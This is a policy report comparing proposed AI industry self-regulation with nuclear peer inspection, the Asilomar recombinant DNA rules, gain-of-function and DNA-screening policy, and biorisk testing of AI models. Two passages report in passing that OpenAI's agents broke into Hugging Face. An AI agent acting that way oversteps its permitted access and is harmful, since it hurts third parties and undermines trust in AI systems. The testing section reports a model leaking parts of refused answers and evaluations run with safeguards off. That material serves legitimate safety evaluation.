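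### Hostages of each other

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees studied how INPO influenced companies it could not punish. He considered self-regulation in nuclear power a success. He argued that after Three Mile Island, each utility's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country. Another meltdown could turn the public against all reactors, even well-run ones, so utilities had a selfish reason to police one another.

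Reactor owners also have a financial stake in one another's safety, because in 1975 Congress changed the Price-Anderson Act to make them share the cost of a large accident. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million of claims. If claims exceed that, the owner of every large reactor in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors could therefore owe about $3.2 billion for an accident at another company's plant. With about 95 reactors, the pool comes to roughly $15 billion.

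Utilities also had little to lose by helping one another. In 1979 most were regional monopolies and state commissions set their prices, so a utility in Georgia lost no customers by teaching one in Ohio how to maintain its pumps. This condition weakened when electricity markets opened to competition in the 1990s, but by then INPO was well established and the other conditions still held.

A utility that ignored INPO also risked attracting the attention of the NRC, which could close its plant, as Philadelphia Electric learned. Rees's account therefore supports using peer inspection alongside a regulator more strongly than using it in place of one.

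### The start-ups

By April 2026 the NRC was planning to cut back inspections of power plants, partly because its chairman, Ho Nieh, had confidence in the industry's own safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But several companies developing new reactors had not joined INPO.

The Department of Energy had chosen nine companies for a pilot programme for advanced reactors. Only one, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, which had 11 members. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was "too early" to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors.

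Aalo has a point, because INPO developed its methods around large conventional plants, and most of the newcomers have not built a reactor yet. INPO has set up a committee to help adapt its methods to their designs. But the start-ups also have less reason to join. Price-Anderson's shared pool covers only reactors that produce at least 100 megawatts of electricity, so the owner of a single very small reactor would not have to pay for someone else's accident, even though an accident at that reactor could make the public afraid of other companies' reactors.

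### Industry bodies for AI

The closest thing to INPO in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes technical guidance and funds research, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. INPO similarly circulates reports about plant incidents. The Forum does not send inspectors to its members or rate them, and it cannot make them follow its guidance.

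Two members, OpenAI and Anthropic, tried something closer to peer inspection in the summer of 2025, when they ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. These tests examined only the models, whereas an INPO team would also have looked at how the company trained them, who could delay a release and what happened when an employee reported a problem.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford paper by Simpson, Ortega and Trager, argues that voluntary industry groups can do useful work because AI companies have so much of the expertise. It draws four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, and makes five recommendations to AI consortia and two to national regulators. Aviation and nuclear power are favourable examples, since a regulator could already ground an unsafe aircraft or close an unsafe plant.

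Offshore oil is a less encouraging example. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that the industry create a safety institute like INPO and warned that the American Petroleum Institute was compromised by its role as a lobbyist. The industry put its new Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a stronger body. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published by The Information in September 2026, reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The body would set standards for testing models before release,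 reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Li Jia, who summarised The Information's report for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, wrote that the planners had not decided whether the body should test models itself, and that they did not expect to cover Meta or many open-source developers at first.

The companies took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. A firm generally has to belong to FINRA before it can sell securities to the public, FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. The AI companies have not said how their authority would enforce its standards. If it had none of those powers, it would be more like INPO and would need pressures like those that made INPO effective.

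The White House obtained voluntary promises from six companies on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint accord that President Trump called "morally binding". It has no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the audit reports or can impose sanctions. The accord also lacks anything like INPO's closed session, where executives learn how their own company compares with the others.

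### Antitrust law

On 18 September four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down AI development. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an industry-wide slowdown, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported him the same day. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

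Executives who endorse an idea on the same day have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and the plaintiffs will have to prove that these executives did. If they did, good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because it thought low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

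INPO's members agreed on how to run reactors without agreeing on how much electricity to produce, and better-run reactors produced more. AI companies could similarly agree on how to inspect one another without agreeing to delay their models. Courts usually judge a common standard by weighing its benefits against any harm to competition, so this would be much safer legally than a joint slowdown. It would still carry some legal risk, because companies can use standards to keep rivals out. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

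Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies an exemption.

### Whether AI companies are hostages

In an October 2026 opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj applied Rees's phrase to the largest AI companies and urged them to learn from nuclear power. He argues that they could regulate themselves before they lose credibility and suffer legal consequences. He considers government regulation essential but thinks the companies can act sooner.

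Bhardwaj's comparison combines two different pressures. An accident at one nuclear plant would hurt every utility, so utilities had a reason to restrain a careless member. He also points out that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, which gives them a reason to copy that company rather than restrain it.

There is some sign that AI companies fear a disaster at one of them would hurt them all. A March 2025 submission from CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued that one large AI disaster could stall innovation much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had set back nuclear power. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* relays a report in The Economist that AI executives share this worry. But the incidents of 2026 have been a weak test of it. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year after Three Mile Island, so even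 utilities with spotless records had to wait. OpenAI's competitors, by contrast, could go on releasing models after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

AI companies don't share liability either. OpenAI faces lawsuits over the break-in, and Anthropic has warned investors about claims over its own products, but neither has to pay for the other's accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear liability law, among other fields, to propose better safety documentation and accountability for AI developers. Congress could go further and create a shared pool. If each of six developers owed up to $5 billion for a catastrophe at any of them, all six would want to know how the others tested their models. Insurers would also have a reason to ask for inspections.

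The most obvious obstacle to peer inspection among AI companies is that they sell similar products to the same customers. An engineer from a rival could learn valuable secrets by watching a model being trained. A permanent inspection staff with strict confidentiality rules would reduce this problem, but it would need people with the right experience. INPO could recruit from a navy that had been running reactors for 25 years, whereas most people who have worked on frontier models have worked for the companies that a new body would inspect. According to Li, the planned authority has considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, as scientific advisers.

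A regulator could fill some of these gaps. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the White House accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight, and Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also wants more than company promises. Philadelphia Electric replaced its leaders while its reactors were shut down on the NRC's orders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company held no federal licence that an agency could suspend.

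## Biologists' rules for their own research

In 1974, molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA before anyone had been harmed, and the next year they wrote rules for resuming them. Nuclear utilities, by contrast, began inspecting one another only after a reactor meltdown.

### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial DNA to genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, which laboratories everywhere used and which also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the experiment.

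Many of the people who had begun working with viruses were biochemists who treated them like chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, recalled in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that researchers handled viruses on open benches and drew cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier.

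By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it still worked. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

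They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they could not punish anyone who ignored them, but the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed the pause. It probably helped that few laboratories could yet do such experiments and that the promised meeting was only seven months away.

### Asilomar

About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast. About 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. Berg had the final say on whom to invite. Sixteen journalists attended after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

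The scientists disagreed for most of the meeting. A working group on bacteria proposed an elaborate set of restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal epidemics, asked which of the group's members had experience handling the organisms that cause such epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little. Watson wanted to end the pause without such restrictions, although he had signed the letter that began it. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained what might happen if somebody got sick, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement of their own.

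The organisers wrote a statement overnight. Just before lunch on the last day, Berg asked for a show of hands on it, and only four or five people voted against. Cohen was one of them, protesting that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

The published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), rests on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It has four levels:

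| Risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from a cold-blooded animal into bacteria | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a mist |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from a mammal into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
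| High | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weak bacteria |

The organisers ranked mammal DNA as riskier than frog DNA because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. They considered some experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, too dangerous for any existing laboratory. They conceded that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and expected to move experiments up or down the risk scale as they learned more.

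The requirement for weak bacteria came from a session that Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led on the second day. If an organism could not survive outside the laboratory, a leak would matter much less. This was defence in depth, with barriers that were unlikely to fail together. If a technician left a cabinet open, the bacteria that escaped would still be too weak to survive outside.

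### The NIH guidelines

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines followed in June 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment (P1 to P4) and a level of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). At EK2, researchers had to use strains of *E. coli* so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A spilled teaspoon of dense culture holds about five billion bacteria, so roughly 50 would survive. At EK3, researchers also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

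The threat of losing a grant was strong because the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research. Congress considered several bills to control the work but passed none, so the rules did not bind private companies, though many promised to follow them.

The NIH began substantially relaxing the rules at the end of 1978. Infectious disease specialists had met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become an epidemic germ. That same year, biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria would rarely make working proteins from them. Laboratories had also gone several years without an accident, though this was weaker evidence because the record was so short.

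Fifty years later, the NIH plans to replace the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that would cover all biological hazards and remove requirements for low-risk work. The public had until 19 October to comment.

### Who defined the problem

Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) and Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* criticised how the scientists had framed the problem. The organisers had decided beforehand that the question was how to keep dangerous organisms inside a laboratory. This made molecular biologists the natural people to answer it and left little room for other questions, such as who would profit from the technology or whether people should use it to alter human beings.

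Some molecular biologists had made a similar complaint at the time. Science for the People, an activist group, sent the conference an open letter whose signers did not believe their own field was "capable of wisely regulating this development alone". The organisers handed out copies but held no formal discussion of it.

Two of the scientists whose advice governments were relying on also had money at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause that both men had called for, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The patent application doesn't show that either man judged the hazards dishonestly, and Cohen voted against the statement that let the research resume.

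Wright also questioned how the rules came to be relaxed. The experts at Falmouth had mostly considered whether a laboratory organism could cause an epidemic, and their answer was reassuring. In her view, officials and scientists then treated that answer as if it also covered smaller dangers, such as illness among laboratory workers, at a time when companies and countries were competing to commercialise the technology.

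The organisers answered some of this criticism. Baltimore told the conference that he and his colleagues had invited people for their expertise or involvement in the science. Berg later said that laboratory safety was the urgent problem, and that a meeting of less than four days could not have settled the ethics of genetic engineering as well. The organisers also let in journalists, which was unusual. A broader meeting might well have agreed on nothing, but the narrow agenda left questions that somebody else had to take up, and often nobody did.

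Biological weapons were the most serious omission from the Asilomar agenda. The organisers knew many participants worried about them but left them out because they expected alarmist reactions, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The organisers pointed out that a 1972 treaty already banned such weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty and sent respected scientists to Asilomar, but it was planning secret weapons work with recombinant DNA. The NIH could not have stopped a foreign weapons programme by withholding grants, so a fuller discussion at Asilomar would probably not have changed Soviet plans much, though it might have made Western biologists take misuse seriously sooner.

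### The citizens of Cambridge

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. The city council held a heated, televised meeting in June 1976, on the day the NIH issued its guidelines, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, feared that something might "crawl out of the laboratory". Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend P3 research while eight residents studied the question. They included a nurse, a physician, a structural engineer, a heating-oil businessman, and Krimsky, who then taught at nearby Tufts University.

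The citizens' board listened to scientists on both sides for several months and recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and passed an ordinance only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The board could follow the technical arguments and reached nearly the same answer as the specialists, though many scientists had expected ignorant people to ban their work. The board's answer also carried more authority with nearby residents than the specialists' did.

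Unlike the federal guidelines, the city's rules also applied to companies. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules of this kind made commercial biotechnology possible around Boston, which now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) explains that the Asilomar principles were meant for academic research, and that companies planning to make products needed standards of their own. The companies did not leave for places with no rules, so regulation evidently did not drive them away. This doesn't prove that regulation attracted them, because MIT, Harvard and the hospitals gave them other reasons to stay.

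### Research that others could misuse

The Asilomar rules concerned accidents. After somebody mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, governments worried more about misuse. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, asked a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, to consider legitimate research that could help someone do harm, now called dual-use research of concern. The Fink report of 2004 identified seven types of experiment that deserved review before they began. It also proposed a new federal advisory body, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) that year.

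The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) faced its first major test in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but hardly ever passed from one person to another. Fouchier's team had submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. In December the NSABB recommended that both journals publish the general findings and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never before advised withholding part of a paper.

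Supporters of full publication said that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Opponents doubted that this benefit was large, and pointed out that nobody could withdraw the information once it was published. A compromise would have given the details only to people with a good reason to see them, but officials could not find a lawful and practical way to do this.

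In January 2012 leading influenza researchers voluntarily stopped such work for 60 days, then extended the pause to a year. In March the NSABB met again to consider revised papers and new information. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained afterwards that the board had heard mainly from people who favoured publication. Both papers appeared within months.

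The NSABB had few options, because both studies were finished, reviewers had read the papers, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. The Fink committee had wanted experts to examine risky experiments before they began. In March 2012 the government adopted a policy of checking research it funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins for seven worrying effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily.

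### The dispute over gain of function

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. Most of it is harmless, but work on pathogens that might start a pandemic is disputed. In 2014 a safety failure at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention potentially exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. That October the US government paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses while it assessed the risks.

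Experts who tried to calculate the danger got very different answers. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby started from records suggesting about two accidental infections for every 1,000 years of work in one high-containment laboratory. They put the chance that such an infection would spread widely at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of roughly one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 per laboratory per year. Fouchier estimated that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, at least three million times less often. He calculated this partly by multiplying the effects of the laboratory's precautions, as if they failed independently. A contractor's long study for the government found too little data on human error in laboratories to estimate absolute risks reliably, so it mainly compared types of research.

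The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review process. The NIH and other funders referred proposals that might create a potential pandemic pathogen to a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services. Critics objected that the panel was secretive and saw only a handful of projects, because the funders decided what to refer. After the Covid pandemic, which some people blame on laboratory research and others on infected animals, the NSABB recommended that the reviews cover more research. A new policy issued in May 2024 combined the existing rules and extended them to more pathogens. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

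President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. It ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy. That policy arrived in July 2026, many months late. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that agencies had suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

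The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) still uses the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but it covers all biological agents instead of a list. It forbids federal funding for research that is likely to have one of the effects and could seriously harm society. A project that might qualify can go ahead only if a single independent body first reviews it and concludes that it doesn't. Each year, that body can also check up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that the policy did not apply to them. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

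Some specialists who wanted tighter control are unhappy with the policy. Lipsitch told reporters that it could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research (Huxiu). The American Society for Microbiology warned that broad prohibitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

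The wording supports Lipsitch. The policy covers a project if experts would expect a harmful result with a "non-trivial likelihood", and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether one chance in 1,000 is trivial. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance that might settle such questions, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The suspensions continue until the new system is working.

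Like the 1976 guidelines, the policy does not stop a company that takes no federal money from doing the forbidden research. Closing that gap would take an act of Congress.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists who need custom DNA usually order it from a company. Since the 2000s, some of these companies have compared each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and checked who the customer is. Five of them founded a consortium in 2009 to agree on a common procedure. Like the scientists at Asilomar, they acted before any law required it, but they were also competing for customers. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner.

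Major American suppliers therefore support laws that would make everyone screen. In November 2026 the White House went part of the way. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by biosecurity staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, describes how the policy works:

1. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA from a certified supplier.
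2. The supplier checks the customer and screens every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a system that NIST has verified.
3. The screening system reports flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier keeps records for at least eight years.
4. Benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

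The full policy takes effect in October 2027, but a supplier that serves only private customers can ignore it. Bills in both chambers of Congress would cover the whole American market. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, gives the reactions of three specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but noted that NIST might not get the money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague. Gronvall pointed out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use.

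Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may follow American screening rules to keep their American customers, without waiting for a treaty. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, hopes that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030, and that 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Screening also matters to people who test AI models for biological risks, because a model's advice is much less dangerous if nobody will sell the user the DNA.

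### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right glove. The building blocks of natural proteins are almost all left-handed. Some biologists hoped to build a bacterium entirely from the opposite forms, because mirror-image molecules resist ordinary enzymes and might work as long-lasting drugs.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror-image bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. The immune systems of people, animals and plants recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, and might fail to recognise a mirror-image one. The predators that normally eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. Nobody could yet build one, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They asked for a halt to work towards mirror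 life unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe, and urged funders not to support such work. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

Scientists gave up less by forgoing mirror bacteria than by pausing recombinant DNA research, since no laboratory had made any and drug companies can make mirror-image molecules by ordinary chemistry. Less than two years after the warning, the American government included mirror organisms in its July 2026 funding ban. Scientists still disagree about whether a formal ban is premature (Huxiu). But the warning was more effective than the NSABB's review of the H5N1 papers because it came before there were any results to publish.

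### Asilomar as a model for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, invited AI researchers, business leaders and scholars to the same conference centre. They agreed on 23 principles for AI, keeping only those that at least 90% of the participants supported. One principle was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The 1975 statement had specified what equipment biologists should use when working with mouse DNA, but the AI principles did not specify what developers should do before training a model. No funder required anyone to follow the AI principles.

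About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the biologists' meeting. This time the organisers put biological weapons on the agenda and invited more people from outside molecular biology. AI was one of five main themes, but the discussion was about what AI could do in biology, rather than whether AI developers should copy the events of 1975. Scheffler's history, published the following month, gives AI developers a reason to be careful with that comparison. If he is right, the specialists' meeting only started the process of making rules for biotechnology, and people in places like Cambridge wrote much of the rest. Similarly, California and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI while Congress has not.

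The scientists at Asilomar also had advantages that AI developers lack. Most worked at universities and could stop for seven months without losing customers. When AI executives endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, some of their subscribers sued them. The biologists' rules also had force because one agency paid for nearly all of the research. Hopkins suggests using federal purchasing to spread DNA screening, and the government could likewise attach safety conditions to the AI it buys. But a developer that earned most of its money from private customers could turn down the contract, while a university biologist in 1976 could rarely afford to turn down an NIH grant.

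## Weapons and biosecurity specialists in the testing of AI models

Since 2023, AI developers have asked biologists to test whether AI models could help someone make a weapon, though they have not copied the Asilomar rules. That year the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt ran an exercise in which students with no scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemics. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested several viruses that might cause one. Nobody checked what the students could have found with a search engine, so the exercise didn't measure how much the chatbots had added. Anthropic meanwhile had specialists question its models, including some from Gryphon Scientific, the contractor that had studied the risks of gain-of-function research for the government.

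Four organisations have done much of the work since then. SecureBio, a nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded, writes biology tests and runs them on AI models, sometimes before release. Its AI team tripled in size during 2025, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). RAND, a research institute that has advised the US government on weapons since the 1940s, studies how AI might help an attacker. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Thomas Inglesby directs, has urged governments to focus on whether AI could help someone bring back a dangerous virus or design a new one. NTI, which began in 2001 by working on nuclear dangers, now also collects specialists' predictions of what AI will be able to do in biology over the next three years.

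All four have received money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave the Johns Hopkins center $16 million in 2017 and RAND more than $15 million in 2023. It had worried about engineered pandemics for years before chatbots became popular, so the groups it supported already had an answer when officials began asking how AI might cause a catastrophe.

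Weapons and biosecurity specialists had some early influence on government rules. RAND researchers advised on President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the reporting threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The specialists' ideas have lasted longer in the frontier safety frameworks that developers write for themselves.

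### Writing a test

Any model useful to biologists contains information a weapon-maker would need, so specialists first have to decide which abilities would be dangerous. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. OpenAI's framework makes a similar distinction.

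Nobody can test these abilities directly without making a weapon, so specialists test a safer skill that a weapon-maker would also need. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025, tests laboratory troubleshooting. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that success in a practical science often depends on experience and on knowledge that is hard to find. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, sometimes with a photograph, and asks which of several statements about it are true. The 322 questions leave out overtly hazardous material.

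A model gets credit only if it picks out all the true statements and no false ones. On a question with five statements, random guessing would succeed one time in 32. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored about 44% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered. Readers need the experts' scores to see that 44% is a high score on this test.

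### Scores in 2026

A year later, the leading models had surpassed every expert. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5's score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in virology | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
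| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with pathogens that worry experts most | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | Knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on these tests except one, who had answered only two of the World Class Biology questions. In Anthropic's own testing that month, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the VCT, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the model's system card. SecureBio now publishes a dashboard of results from nine companies over more than three years and finds that scores are still rising.

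Comparing one model's score with another's can be misleading. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out every VCT question with a picture, 172 of the 279 in the version it used. Refusals cause a bigger problem. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen test but did better than GPT-5.5 on the few questions it answered. Refusals give testers good evidence about a model's safeguards but none about what it knows.

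On some tasks, GPT-5.5 also refused the request but included part of the original answer in the safer alternative it offered. Three SecureBio biologists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours in conversation with the model. They thought it would be less useful to novices because it tended to withhold practical details, but that experienced scientists could still benefit from its advice on research direction. In one conversation, it proposed experiments very close to those in a then-unpublished study. The biologists did not systematically try to defeat the safeguards, so they could not say how well the safeguards would work against a determined user.

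### The trial with 153 novices

A high score doesn't show that a beginner could act on the model's advice. The largest public trial to test this ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience.

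- A random draw put 77 of them in a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with biology filters off. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.
- Everyone had 39 sessions of four hours each. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory methods.
- They worked on five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together the tasks modelled how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence.
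- The staff who judged the results did not know which group a participant belonged to.

The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. A later analysis that combined all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not have an enormous effect, but they may have helped a fair amount or not at all.

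The AI group did better on some secondary measures. In that group, 69% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The share of people who reached a given step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

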